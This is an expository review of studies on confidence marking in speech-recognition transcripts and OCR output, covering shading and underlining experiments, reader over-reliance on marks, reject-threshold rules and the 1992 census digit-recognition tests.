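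Vertanen and Kristensson are more likely to be right than Kuhn and colleagues. They make a specific claim about the design of the experiment, which Vertanen repeats in the later thesis. The abstract of the 2006 study is consistent with this claim, since it describes a comparison between two editors. Kuhn and colleagues give the result in half a sentence of a literature review, with no figures. Vertanen and Kristensson did have some reason to play down earlier work, because they were presenting a new experiment on the same subject.

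A study with no unshaded condition can still seem to show a benefit if it compares shaded and unshaded errors in the same transcripts. Suppose people fixed 70% of the shaded errors and 50% of the unshaded ones. Shading might have caused the difference, but so might the words themselves. Whittaker and colleagues noted that the recogniser was bad at names, and names are also among the words people most want to get right. If many shaded errors were in names, people would have fixed more of them even in plain black text. To rule this out, an experimenter has to show similar errors to some people with shading and to others without it.

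So the claim in the abstract is best read as a hypothesis. The study is reasonable evidence that a menu changes how people correct a transcript, and it records what people thought of shading, but it probably can't be used to estimate how many more errors they found because of the shading.

### Why a rating of 4.1 is weak evidence

In a questionnaire, participants rated the shading 4.1 out of 5 for being "helpful for identifying mistakes", where 5 meant complete agreement. But people are poor judges of how well shading helps them find mistakes, because they remember the errors it helped them find and don't know about the unshaded ones they missed.

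Vertanen adds that participants may simply be polite, citing Reeves and colleagues, who found that people hesitate to criticise a system when they think the experimenter worked hard on it. Participants may also wrongly believe they did better with the marks. Vertanen's own participants gave red underlining 4.7 out of 7 for helping them locate errors, although it did not significantly improve their overall detection rate.

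Measured from the lowest possible score to the highest, 4.1 out of 5 is 78% of the way up and 4.7 out of 7 is 62%, so by this measure Burke and colleagues' participants were more enthusiastic. Their shading may have worked better, or people may like marks more when the transcript is worse. The difference could equally come from the wording of the question.

### Should people skip doubtful words or check them?

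According to Vertanen, Burke and colleagues shaded the transcripts to make voicemail quicker to read by playing down low-confidence words, although the questionnaire asked about identifying mistakes. Schmandt's dictaphone had similarly made doubtful keywords faint. People correcting a transcript need to look at the low-confidence words, which this kind of shading encourages readers to skip.

In the 100-word transcript used earlier, a reader who skips the 12 marked words is left with 88, of which 4 are wrong. The share of wrong words falls from 10% to 4.5%, but the reader also misses 6 correct words, which a corrector would need only a moment to check.

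The higher threshold in the same example marks 25 words. A reader who skips them is left with 75 words, only 2 of them wrong, but loses 17 correct words. A corrector finds two more errors than at the lower threshold by making 11 more quick checks, which may well be worthwhile. Readers who skip marked words therefore generally need a lower threshold than correctors do.

A reader who ignores the grey text may also miss important words. In the fitness-centre message, they would learn the opening hours, but not that they were for the fitness room and the pool. They would also miss the street corner. Grey text helps such a reader only if the missing words are unimportant or easy to guess from the rest.

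The style of marking should match its purpose. Grey letters are less noticeable, which suits readers who want to skip doubtful words, but a corrector would probably do better with marking that stands out. Amento and colleagues list bold, coloured, underlined, highlighted and blinking letters as alternatives to grey, apparently treating the choice as a matter of taste. Whittaker and colleagues had a third purpose, which was for people to keep reading the grey words but trust them less. SCANMail suited this purpose because readers who doubted the words could select them and listen to them.

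### Dimmed words and fast speech

The best test of shading for readers came in 2004, two years before the voicemail study. In *Improving Speech Playback Using Time-Compression and Speech Recognition*, Vemuri, DeCamp and colleagues tested whether transcripts helped people follow speeded-up recordings. The text was white on a black screen, and words the recogniser scored lower were dimmer. The scores measured how well each word fitted the sound and were not true confidence scores, but higher-scoring words were much more often right.

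Thirty-four people heard 38 clips from conference talks, each about 20 seconds long at normal speed, and then answered factual questions about them. Playback speed rose during the session from normal to 3.5 times that. The automatic transcripts were poor, with an average WER of 42%. Each person saw all five kinds of display, in random order.

| On the screen during playback | Questions answered correctly |
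|---|---|
| Perfect transcript | 68% |
| Automatic transcript, doubtful words dimmed | 62% |
| Automatic transcript, all words equally bright | 57% |
| Transcript of a different recording | 48% |
| No transcript | 47% |

The second and third displays differed only in dimming, so comparing them tests its effect. People answered 5 percentage points more questions correctly with dimming, but the difference was not statistically significant. There were about 258 answers for each display. If we treat every answer as independent, which is a simplification, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points worse to 13 points better. The experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit, though Vertanen and Kristensson summarise the result as no difference in comprehension.

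Vemuri and colleagues found another hint that dimming helps. The perfect transcript was significantly better than the evenly bright one, but not significantly better than the dimmed one. This is weak evidence, because the dimmed transcript could fall between the other two by chance. They rightly say it is too early to conclude that dimming helps.

At the five slower playback speeds, up to 2.25 times normal, people averaged about 83% correct with dimming and 71% without. At the five faster speeds, they averaged 43% with dimming and 46% without. Perhaps dimming helps only when there is enough time to read. But each speed's figures come from 20 to 28 answers per display, and some are plainly noise. At normal speed, people shown the transcript of a different recording got 90% right, while those with a perfect transcript got 80%. A new experiment would have to confirm the pattern before anyone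 relied on it.

These listeners could still hear any dimmed words they skipped on the screen. A voicemail user who reads the transcript without playing the message would miss the words they skipped.

### Captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers

Many deaf and hard-of-hearing people can't check a caption against the sound, so a misleading word causes them more trouble. Researchers have proposed using confidence scores to emphasise the words that are probably right, so that readers can concentrate on those and ignore likely errors. This is similar to greying out doubtful words, which also makes the reliable ones stand out.

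The results are mixed, judging by Kuhn and colleagues' review. Shiver and Wolfe (2015) found strong interest in confidence marking, but people who tried it found it neither useful nor disruptive. Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017) studied captions for one-on-one meetings, and some of their participants preferred no marking once they had used it. People may like the idea of confidence marking more than the experience of it, which is another reason to be careful with questionnaires.

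Piquard-Kipffer and colleagues (2015) had a more favourable result. According to Kuhn and colleagues, highlighting the words that the recogniser classified as correct improved deaf readers' confidence and comprehension. But the study was a "qualitative investigation", according to its title, so it is better evidence of how readers responded to the display than of how much more they understood.

Some disappointment is unsurprising, because a caption reader often can't do much about a doubtful word. Live captions move on within seconds, and rereading a phrase may mean missing the next one. In a one-on-one meeting, the reader can ask the other person to repeat something, so marking a doubtful name or time could be worth the distraction. Interrupting a lecture is harder, and the reader may learn from the mark only that something has been lost.

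## Red underlining and the errors it missed: Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008

Someone correcting a dictated text can check every marked word, whereas a caption reader can do little about a doubtful one. Vertanen and Kristensson, at the University of Cambridge, asked whether marks help such a corrector find errors, not how long the errors take to fix. Unlike the earlier dictation experiments, theirs counted marked and unmarked errors separately. Vertanen's thesis reports the same experiment in more detail.

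### The red line and the gap

The display drew a red line, three pixels thick, under the words of the transcript. Computers mix each colour from red, green and blue, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and the display worked out the mix from the word's confidence score, c:

colour = (1, c, c)

A score of 0 gives pure red (1, 0, 0), and a score of 1 gives white (1, 1, 1), which is invisible on a white background. In the example "the cat sat", "cat" (0.6) would have a clear pink line, "the" (0.8) a paler one and "sat" (1.0) no visible one.

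Where a word might be missing, the display left a gap and underlined that too. The gap's width depended on the score of the "no word" candidate:

width in pixels = 1 + 15 × (1 − c)

Vertanen and Kristensson made doubtful gaps wider because people can click a large target faster than a small one. Gaps could be up to 16 pixels wide, but most were probably much narrower. A gap appeared only where "no word" scored higher than every other candidate. If there was only one other candidate, "no word" needed a score of at least 0.5, which limited the gap to 8.5 pixels. The gap after "cat" would be 7 pixels wide, or about 1.5 millimetres on the laptop they used.

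### One click for each error

Sixteen volunteers from the university campus, aged 22 to 33, spent about ten minutes training the recogniser on their voices. Each then dictated 40 paragraphs of news text, 20 with marks and 20 without, in an order that varied from person to person. The paragraphs averaged 20 words. Each one disappeared from the screen before its transcript appeared, so participants had to spot errors from memory and from what made sense.

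Participants were told to find all the errors "quickly and accurately". One click fixed an error, and the software recorded any click on a correct word as a mistake. Participants decided when a paragraph was finished.

Vertanen wanted participants to see about as many errors as a beginner would get from a commercial product. Dragon NaturallySpeaking 9, a dictation program of the time, had a word error rate (WER) of 7.9% on recordings of 24 novices. The Cambridge recogniser, a research system, had a WER of 8.5% in the experiment, about a third of the rate in Suhm's experiment. Participants' individual rates ranged from 4.2% to 15.9%. A paragraph contained 1.7 errors on average, and each person saw about 34 errors with marks and another 34 without.

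### No clear difference overall

With marks, people took slightly longer and found slightly more errors.

| | Without marks | With marks | Plausible range for the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per paragraph | 9.0 s | 9.7 s | 0.9 s faster to 2.3 s slower |
| Detection rate | 81% | 84% | 4 points lower to 10 points higher |

The ranges follow from the paper's test statistics. Neither difference was statistically significant, which usually requires a p-value below .05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if marks had no effect, and it was .37 for time and .39 for detection.

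The time result still indicates that marks of this quality probably don't make people more than about 10% faster at finding errors, and may well make them slower. Suhm's experiment could not rule out a gain of that size.

Even with one-click repairs, the times include more than reading. People needed 0.25 seconds a word on error-free transcripts, which is ordinary reading speed. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute, or about 0.25 seconds a word. Vertanen found that the time roughly doubled when 10% of the words were wrong. A 20-word paragraph with two errors would then take about 10 seconds instead of 5, so each error added about 2.5 seconds to notice, check and click on.

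People found every error in 46% of the paragraphs and none in 7%. The paragraphs in which they found none all had a word error rate below 20%. Vertanen suggests that the errors in worse transcripts were too conspicuous for anyone to miss them all.

### Marked and unmarked errors

After seeing the overall result, Vertanen and Kristensson tried to find out why the marks had not helped. They divided the errors at a confidence score of 0.9, the effective threshold for underlining.

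| | Without marks | With marks | Change | Plausible range for the true change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked errors (score 0.9 or below) | 81% | 92% | +11 points | +5 to +17 | .001 |
| Unmarked errors (score above 0.9) | 82% | 71% | −11 points | −24 to +2 | .085 |

Nothing was underlined in the "without marks" condition, but the recogniser still scored every word, so the researchers could identify the errors that would have been underlined. People found 81% of those errors and 82% of the others, so low-scoring errors were not simply easier to spot. The rise to 92% with underlining is therefore good evidence that underlining an error helps people find it. The voicemail study had no such comparison.

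The evidence that people missed more of the unmarked errors is only suggestive. The change was just as large, but participants differed much more from one another. With marks, their detection rates had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points for unmarked errors and 9 for marked ones. Each person probably had only about 13 unmarked errors to find in that condition, so missing one or two more would lower the rate by 11 points. The paper's abstract nevertheless states without qualification that people found these errors less often.

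The timing of the analysis is another reason for caution, because researchers who look for an explanation afterwards can divide their data in many ways, and some divisions will show a difference by chance. Vertanen and Kristensson also chose the cut-off by judging when the line became visible, and a different cut-off would have moved some errors from one group to the other. The result for marked errors is strong enough that, even if it were one of ten comparisons, the usual correction would raise its p-value only to .01. The result for unmarked errors is not strong enough to withstand the same correction.

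It is fairly safe to say that marks changed which errors people found. With marks, people did 21 points better on the errors that were marked and 1 point worse on those that weren't. That 22-point difference would be statistically significant even on the least favourable assumption about how the two changes are related, but most of the evidence for it comes from the improvement on marked errors. Kuhn and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that marks draw attention both to errors and away from them, but the evidence that they draw it away is much weaker.

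### What share of the errors did the display mark?

Vertanen and Kristensson don't report coverage directly, but their averages allow an estimate. Let q be the share of errors that were marked. With marks on, people found 92% of the marked errors, 71% of the unmarked ones and 84% of all errors, so

84 = 92 × q + 71 × (1 − q)

which gives q = 13/21, or about 62%. This is an inference, not a published result. Rounding in the three percentages would allow anything from 57% to 67%, and because they are averages across people who met different numbers of errors, the equation holds only roughly.

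The estimate helps settle what the published error rates for the marks mean. The paper defines its 3.4% "false accept rate" as "non-underlined words that were errors". In the conclusion of the thesis chapter, Vertanen writes instead that the system failed to underline 3% of the erroneous words. If that were right, coverage would be 97%, nearly all errors would have been found at the 92% rate, and the overall detection rate would have been about 91%, not 84%.

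The next table shows what 62% coverage implies for 1,000 words. It uses the WER of 8.5% and the thesis's figure for the share of correct words that the display underlined, about 8% (7.7% before rounding).

| | Wrong words | Right words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 53 | 70 | 123 |
| Unmarked | 32 | 845 | 877 |
| Total | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

The 32 unmarked errors are 3.6% of the unmarked words and 3.2% of all words. Both are close to the reported 3.4%, so that figure is almost certainly a share of the unmarked words, as the paper's explanation suggests, or possibly of all words. The sentence in the thesis is probably a slip, but a designer who relied on it would believe that 3% of errors were unmarked when the true figure was nearer 38%.

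The 7.7% is ambiguous too. The paper describes it as "underlined words that were correct", which could mean a share of the underlined words. That would put 92% of the underlines on errors, which is hard to believe when the display marked words with scores as high as 0.9. The thesis's reading is more plausible here and gives a precision of 53/123, or 43%. By these estimates, the 2008 display was about as good as those Kuhn and colleagues could build from recent recognisers.

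Mangu and colleagues warn that scores of this kind tend to be too high, which is probably part of the reason so many errors had scores above 0.9.

The marks clearly helped people find the errors they marked, even though the display looks useless by Suhm's measure, tagging accuracy. It classified about 90% of the words correctly, while a display with no marks would have scored 91.5%. Tagging accuracy counts each of the 70 false alarms as heavily as an unmarked error, but the false alarms seem to have done little harm. Vertanen and Kristensson had worried that people would click on every red line to get rid of it. People clicked on a correct word only 0.20 times per paragraph with marks and 0.27 times without, a difference that could easily be chance. A typical paragraph had about 1.4 false alarms, so people must have looked at most of them and left them alone, or ignored them.

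The marks probably changed which errors remained in the finished text more than how many. In the 1,000-word example, people working without marks would miss about 16 errors, 10 with low confidence scores and 6 with high ones. With marks they would miss about 13, but 9 of those would be unmarked. A second corrector who looked only at the underlined words could find at most 4 of the 13.

Vertanen describes the display as at a "break-even point". A gain of 11 points on marked errors and a loss of 11 points on unmarked ones would cancel if half the errors were marked. With 62% marked, the net benefit is about 3 points.

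### Did people trust the marks too much?

The overall detection rate did not improve, and Vertanen and Kristensson conclude that a loss somewhere must have offset the gain on marked errors. The experiment was too small to support that inference. If people had still found 82% of the unmarked errors, the overall rate would have been about 88%, 7 points above the baseline, and the results do not rule out a true gain of that size. The evidence for a loss is therefore the comparison of detection rates for unmarked errors, which had a p-value of .085.

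If the loss is real, it most likely happened because people trusted the marks and stopped actively checking the other words, according to Vertanen and Kristensson. People can't have stopped reading the unmarked words, since they still found 71% of the errors there. Skipping the 17 or 18 unmarked words in a typical paragraph would also have saved more than 4 seconds at the usual reading speed, but the results are barely compatible with a saving of even 1 second. If trust was the cause, people probably read everything but checked the unmarked words less carefully.

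Another explanation is that a red line draws attention away from the words around it, whether or not the reader trusts it. A designer might solve that problem with a paler or thinner line, but not a problem caused by readers' trust in the underlining.

The same question comes up in research on mammograms. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reviews experiments in which software put a box around suspicious areas. People found more cancers when the box was in the right place, but when it was in the wrong place or absent, they missed more than people who never saw boxes. Kunar and colleagues had attributed this to over-reliance on the software, but Kunar notes that the boxes might also affect judgement just by drawing attention.

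A preregistered experiment, with its methods and main hypotheses set out in advance, comes closer to separating the two. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) had 163 people look for a rotated letter T among rotated Ls on a noisy background. One group had no cues. The other two saw a red circle around one letter whenever a T was present. The circle was around the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. Nobody told these groups how reliable the circles were, but they could find out during 50 practice trials with feedback.

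| Red circles | T found when circled | T found when not circled | T found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right (75%) | 89% | 42% | 78% |
| Usually wrong (25%) | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| None | – | 63% | 63% |

The circles were equally conspicuous in both groups, but people missed more of the letters outside them only when the circles were reliable. This result is much more consistent with trust in the circles than with distraction. It also makes the drop that Vertanen and Kristensson observed more believable than their p-value does. The comparison isn't exact, because reading a sentence for sense differs from searching for a shape. A paragraph can also contain several errors, whereas there was never more than one T to find, so a circle around the wrong letter gave people a reason to stop looking.

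Vertanen and Kristensson expect highly accurate confidence scores to help people find more errors overall. The letter experiment supports this, since the group with reliable circles did best. But it also suggests that as marks become more reliable, people may look less carefully at unmarked text and be more likely to miss the errors there. Improving a recogniser's confidence scores should therefore help less than the rise in coverage alone would predict.

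Showing the marks later might reduce the problem. In one of Kunar's experiments, volunteers with no training in reading mammograms searched each image without help before the software's boxes appeared. They missed fewer cancers overall than when the boxes were there from the start, and raised no more false alarms. People correcting a transcript could similarly proofread plain text first, then switch on the underlining for a second look. That would take longer, and it might tempt them to hurry the first reading. Leaving the choice to the user may not work, because when the boxes were optional, people asked for them on only 34% of trials.

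### Wrong, extra and missing words

The display had a special way of showing missing words, so Vertanen checked whether marks helped with one type of error more than another.

| Type of error | Share of all errors | Found without marks | Found with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions (wrong words) | 68% | 81% | 85% |
| Insertions (extra words) | 13% | 86% | 85% |
| Deletions (missing words) | 19% | 73% | 73% |

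None of the differences was statistically significant. Missing words were the hardest to find, and the gaps made no difference on average. With marks on, each person had only about six missing words and four extra ones to find, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

The 7-pixel gaps may also have been too small, since they are easy to mistake for ordinary spaces between words, even with a red line beneath them. Some missing words would have had no visible gap because the recogniser put the probability that nobody had spoken there above 90%. Vertanen does not report how many missing words had a visible gap and how many had none, which would show whether the design or the scores were at fault.

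### What people preferred

When asked to choose, 11 of the 16 participants (69%) preferred the version with marks. If all 16 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence of a general preference. Like the voicemail users' ratings, it is even weaker evidence of how well the marks worked.

One participant who liked the underlining wrote that it "drew attention to subtle errors that might otherwise have been missed", which matches the result for marked errors. Among those who preferred plain text, one ignored the underlining, another found it not very accurate, and a third preferred to read the whole sentence rather than focus on single words. The third objection is sensible, because often the only sign of a wrong word is that it doesn't fit the sentence. Someone who skips from one underlined word to the next may miss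 the context they need to judge any word, marked or unmarked.

### How far the result applies

The experiment tested only one threshold. Vertanen points out that people might start to ignore the underlining if there were more of it, and might think the rest of the text needed no proofreading if there were less. The letter experiment suggests that this second problem does occur. Other colours might have worked better than shades of red, since the palest lines were nearly invisible even though they marked words that the recogniser had rated as somewhat uncertain.

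Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that marks become less useful as transcripts get worse, because so many words are marked that people ignore the marks and read everything. Vertanen thinks that marks might help more when errors are rare and people have come to assume that the transcript is right. The confidence scores would have to be good enough to pick out the occasional suspect word, and the experiment can't show whether marks would help more in this case.

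The participants, like Suhm's, had just read each text aloud, an advantage that many correctors lack. Someone correcting another person's recording would probably find fewer than 81% of the errors in a plain transcript. Marks might then help more, by showing where to listen again, or do more harm, if the corrector has little else to rely on.

Finally, the texts contained only words from the recogniser's 5,000-word vocabulary. Vertanen chose them so that a research system would make about as few errors as a commercial one. But real dictation contains many names and technical terms, and a recogniser must replace any word outside its vocabulary with words from within it, often getting neighbouring words wrong too. The experiment did not test whether such replacements would get low scores, although a wrong name in a letter or a wrong drug in a medical report may be the error that a corrector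 most needs to find.

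## Flagged characters in scanned text

OCR software can print a symbol in place of a character it could not read, which a speech recogniser cannot do for an unfamiliar name. OCR researchers call this a reject, and they use "substitution" for a character that the software misreads without warning. A reject is easy to find, and someone with the page at hand can usually type the right character in a second or two, but a substitution stays in the text until a reader notices it. Designers therefore try to turn substitutions into rejects without rejecting too many correctly read characters.

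### Rejects and suspects

The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested commercial OCR systems every year from 1992 to 1996. Rice, Jenkins and Nartker (1995), in *The Fourth Annual Test of OCR Accuracy*, describe two kinds of mark that these systems put in their output. A tilde takes the place of a character that the software could not recognise. A caret goes in front of a character that the software did print, but with low confidence. Their example has both:

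> This sentenc~ conta^lns reject charact~rs an^d suspect markars.

Three of the four errors have marks: the two tildes and the "l" in "contains". The fourth, the second "a" in "markars", is unmarked. The caret before the "d" in "and" is a false alarm. Coverage and precision are both 75%.

A tilde is easy to notice, but it replaces the software's best guess, which may have been right. A third option is to show the reader the original word. Adobe Capture, the program Hartley and Crumpton used in *Quality of OCR for Degraded Text Images*, could leave a small picture of a doubtful word in the text instead of a transcription. People can often read the picture, but a search won't find the word. On old documents from the Los Alamos archive, Capture flagged many words it had read correctly and failed to flag a few it had misread.

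How a test counts rejects can change what designers build. ExperVision's *Annual Test of OCR Accuracy by DOE & UNLV* reports that the first Nevada test counted a reject as an error, just like a wrong letter. Under that rule a system should always guess, since even a poor guess is sometimes right. Designers can also make rejects look more precise than they are. *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) mentions a digit reader whose makers deliberately submitted an impossible character as the reading for 90% of its rejects. Those readings were bound to be wrong, so nearly all the rejects were errors and the system's rejection looked extremely precise.

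### When is a character worth rejecting?

Chow worked out a rule for when to reject a character instead of classifying it. VisionBib's *General Character Recognition Issues* lists Chow's 1957 paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then describes how errors and rejects trade off under the best possible rule.

Let R be the cost of a reject, which is mainly the time someone takes to look at the image and type the character. Let E be the cost of an error that stays in the text, and p the probability that the software's best guess is right. Accepting the guess costs (1 − p) × E on average. Rejecting it costs R whether the guess was right or wrong. The software should therefore reject when

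(1 − p) × E > R, which is the same as p < 1 − R/E

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states that the classifier should abstain when the expected loss from deciding is higher than the loss assigned to abstaining.

Suppose typing a character takes 2 seconds, and the owner of the data would spend up to 20 seconds to remove an error. The threshold for accepting a character is then 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. If the software gives a handwritten digit a probability of 0.85 of being a 5, accepting it would lose 0.15 × 20 = 3 seconds on average. Typing it takes only 2, so the software should reject it. At 0.95, the average loss is 1 second, so the software should accept it. If the owner would spend up to 200 seconds to remove an error, the threshold would rise to 0.99, and the software should reject both digits.

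This is the earlier rule for highlighting words, p < M / (M + F), with F = R and M = E − R, because an error that the software rejects still takes R to fix.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If digits that score 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, a threshold of 0.9 accepts digits that would be better retyped. Chow also showed that, under the optimum rule, the error rate can be calculated from the rejects alone, which would suit a library with millions of pages and no correct text to compare them with. Newspaper digitisers supply a similar figure, a predicted word accuracy for each page, but *OCR and its problems* warns that an algorithm in the software produces this figure without comparing the output with the text on the page. If the software's probabilities are too high, it will mark too few errors and also underestimate how many the page contains.

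### Two digit readers in the 1992 census test

Staff at the US Census Bureau had heard for almost three decades that machines would soon read handwriting. In 1992 the bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited developers to demonstrate that their systems could. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports results from 26 organisations. The test used images of single characters, including 58,646 digits, hand-printed by about 500 high-school students.

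Most entrants gave each digit a confidence score. The organisers could therefore reject the digits with the lowest scores, a few more at a time, and calculate the error rate among the rest. Nobody actually retyped the rejects, so the resulting curves are calculations from machine output. Geist and Wilkinson found that one formula fits nearly all of them:

e(r) = [(e₀ − m) × exp(−r/r₀) + m] / (1 − r)

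Here r is the share of digits rejected and e₀ is the error rate with no rejects. The constant m stands for errors that the confidence scores don't help to find, and r₀ sets how quickly the findable errors run out. For the German company AEG, the fitted values are e₀ = 0.0347, m = 0.0011 and r₀ = 0.0525. For the American company OCR Systems, they are e₀ = 0.0155, m = 0.0134 and r₀ = 0.0348. With these values, the formula gives the following results for 10,000 digits.

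| Digits rejected | AEG: errors left | AEG: error rate | OCR Systems: errors left | OCR Systems: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 347 | 3.47% | 155 | 1.55% |
| 500 | 141 | 1.48% | 139 | 1.46% |
| 1,000 | 61 | 0.68% | 135 | 1.50% |
| 1,500 | 30 | 0.36% | 134 | 1.58% |

With no rejects, OCR Systems makes the fewest errors of any entrant, and fewer than half as many as AEG. After 500 rejects, the two have the same number of errors left, and after 1,000, AEG has fewer than half as many as OCR Systems.

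When the AEG system's least confident digits are rejected first, each successive batch contains fewer errors. Of the first 500 digits rejected, 206 are wrong (41%). The next 500 include 80 errors (16%), and the 500 after that include 31 (6%). Geist and Wilkinson call this process inherently inefficient, because each batch of rejects leaves fewer errors for the next to catch. AEG made 347 errors in total. With perfect confidence scores, the first 347 rejects would include all of them, but AEG's include only about 160.

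The scores from OCR Systems were of little use for finding errors. The first 500 digits it rejected included 16 errors, while 500 digits picked at random would include about 8. Rejects after the first 500 were no more likely to be errors than random digits. OCR Systems was the more accurate of the two products, so a comparison by accuracy alone would have favored it, even though its remaining errors were much harder to find.

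Whether that choice is a mistake depends on how much time an error takes. If a reject takes 2 seconds and an error takes 20, then by Chow's rule the software should keep rejecting digits as long as the next one has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. For AEG this means about 975 rejects, and the rejects and remaining errors together take about 54 minutes. OCR Systems should reject nothing, since even its least certain digits are more than 90% likely to be right, and its total is 52 minutes. If an error takes 50 seconds instead, the lowest totals are 75 minutes for AEG and 128 for OCR Systems.

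These sums assume that the typist gets every reject right, which is generous because some rejects will be digits that people can't read either.

Whole handwritten answers were much harder for the systems to read than single digits. In a second test in 1994, described in *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* (Wilson, Geist and colleagues, 1996), systems read entries from 1990 census forms and got between 40% and 80% of them wrong. When the best system rejected half its answers, 6.3% of the rest were still wrong, and a census office using it would have had to type the rejected half by hand.

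### What a person did with the same digits

Geist also read the first 10,000 digits, at about two a second, marking any that seemed ambiguous with a question mark. Geist typed 122 question marks and got 35 digits wrong. If the question marks count as errors, the error rate is 1.57%, almost exactly the rate for OCR Systems. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that machines were approaching human performance on separate digits.

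Geist and the best machine made about the same number of mistakes, but Geist knew which digits were doubtful. With Geist's question marks counted as rejects, only 0.35% of the remaining digits were wrong. At the same rejection rate, the best machine's error rate was more than four times as high.

This result comes from one person, who was also helping to run the test, so it is little evidence of how much people vary. Still, some human benchmark is needed. Wilkinson, Garris and Geist, in *Machine-assisted human classification of segmented characters for OCR testing and training* (1993), point out that someone could draw four ambiguous shapes that together stand for all ten digits. No person or machine could read those shapes correctly without seeing the rest of the number.

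Geist and Wilkinson thought that a human classifier would readily reject an unclear digit but would struggle to put a number on the doubt, whereas a machine can easily produce one for every digit. By 1996, Wilson and colleagues had reported that the newer machines, if they rejected enough digits, made fewer errors than people on the ones they accepted.

Commercial systems used this difference to divide the work. The machine read the form, and a typist saw only the images it rejected. Wilson and colleagues write that OCR is "economically valueless" if people have to check all of its output. For that reason nobody looked at the accepted characters, and any substitutions went straight into the database. Researchers later tried a similar arrangement with lecture transcripts.

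This is defensible for forms because the buyer can measure the errors in advance. Wilson and colleagues recommend having people type a small but typical sample, scoring the machine against it and then choosing a threshold that gives an acceptable error rate. The sample should not be the one used to train the machine, because a machine does unusually well on its training data and a threshold chosen there would let through more errors than the buyer expected. They also advise repeating the measurement from time to time, in case the forms change.

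### Suspect marks in the Nevada tests

A census typist sees one rejected image at a time, but someone correcting a scanned report sees the whole text and can choose how many flagged characters to check. The 1995 Nevada test measured the benefit of each extra check, using more than three million printed characters from business letters, government reports, magazines and newspapers.

Rice and colleagues simulated an editor who checks the tildes first, then the characters marked with carets, from most to least doubtful. After each step, a program calculated how accurate the text would be if the editor had fixed every marked error checked so far. The simulated editor never overlooks a marked error and never notices an unmarked one nearby, but Vertanen and Kristensson's participants missed 8% of the underlined errors and found most of those that weren't underlined.

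By checking 0.5% of the characters, the editor could fix between 20% and 45% of the errors. Checking more characters brought smaller and smaller gains, because a growing share of the marks were false alarms. The same happened with AEG's digits.

Suppose a text of 10,000 characters contains 100 errors, which is 99% accuracy. An editor checks the first 50 marked characters and fixes between 20 and 45 errors, raising the accuracy to between 99.2% and 99.45%. If each check can fix only one error, the precision of these marks is between 40% and 90%. That is a large improvement for a minute or two of work, but between 55 and 80 errors remain.

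Checking half a percent of the characters can't raise accuracy by much more than half a percentage point, however good the marks are. ExperVision reports that in the 1994 test on government documents, its own software got 97.51% of the characters right and a rival, EDT ImageReader, got 95.52%. Correcting half a percent of the characters, all of them errors, would have raised the scores to about 98.0% and 96.0%. ImageReader's corrected text would still have had more errors than ExperVision's uncorrected text, so a buyer of ImageReader would have gained more from switching software than from checking the marks. ExperVision came first in that test and has an obvious reason to publicise it, but the figures come from the university.

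Some errors go unmarked at every threshold. If the software drops a character, there is nothing to put a caret in front of. It may also skip a whole block of text, and the marks on the rest of the page don't show that the block is missing. The Nevada researchers outlined the text on each page by hand before this part of the test, so their curves don't include skipped blocks. In ordinary use, the software often has to find the text itself.

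### When does correcting beat retyping?

Flagging characters is useful only if the scanned text is worth correcting. Cushman, Ojha and Daniels (1990), in *Usable OCR*, asked how well OCR must perform to be usable. An obvious benchmark is the time it would take to type the page from scratch, which can be used to roughly estimate the minimum performance needed.

Take a page of 400 words, or about 2,000 characters. At 40 words a minute, typing it takes 600 seconds. Reading it takes about 100 seconds at ordinary speed, and comparing it with the original perhaps doubles that to 200. If moving to an error and retyping the word takes 5 seconds, as in the Tokyo model, correction is faster when

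200 + 5 × errors < 600

This allows up to 80 errors, or an accuracy of at least 96%. ExperVision's 97.51% would leave about 50 errors on the page, which take 450 seconds to correct. EDT ImageReader's 95.52% would leave about 90, which take 650 seconds, longer than retyping. A typist who manages 80 words a minute needs only 300 seconds to retype the page, so OCR would have to be at least 99% accurate. The calculation leaves out the typist's own mistakes, which would count in favour of OCR, and assumes that every error is in a different word.

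Errors also vary widely between pages, which the average doesn't show. In the 1995 test, the worst fifth of the government pages had roughly 70% to 80% of the errors. If ExperVision's errors were spread like that, five pages with 250 errors in total would have at least 175 of them on one page. Correcting all five would take 2,250 seconds. Retyping the worst page and correcting the other four would take less than 1,800 seconds, saving at least a fifth of the time without marking any characters. A reliable accuracy estimate for each page might therefore help more than marks on individual characters.

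All of these times are calculations. Hartley and Crumpton also had to rely on what they call common sense, because acceptable error rates had not "been studied much". Their formula for the work of correcting a page gives an unmarked error a weight of 0.7 and a false alarm a weight of 1. They don't explain the weights, and it is hard to see why a false alarm, which needs only a glance, would take more work than an error that someone must first find. Neither the Nevada tests nor the census tests compared people correcting the same text with and without marks, so they can't show whether a caret makes people less careful with the characters around it, though the speech experiments offer some relevant evidence.

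### Every 7 on one screen

A checker can also look for confident errors without using confidence scores. The software cuts out the image of every character it read as a 7 and shows these images together in a grid. If one of them is really a 1, it stands out from its neighbours, and the checker clicks on it before moving on to the grid of 8s. Because the checker is looking for odd shapes instead of reading, an error made with a confidence of 0.99 looks just as odd as one made with a confidence of 0.5.

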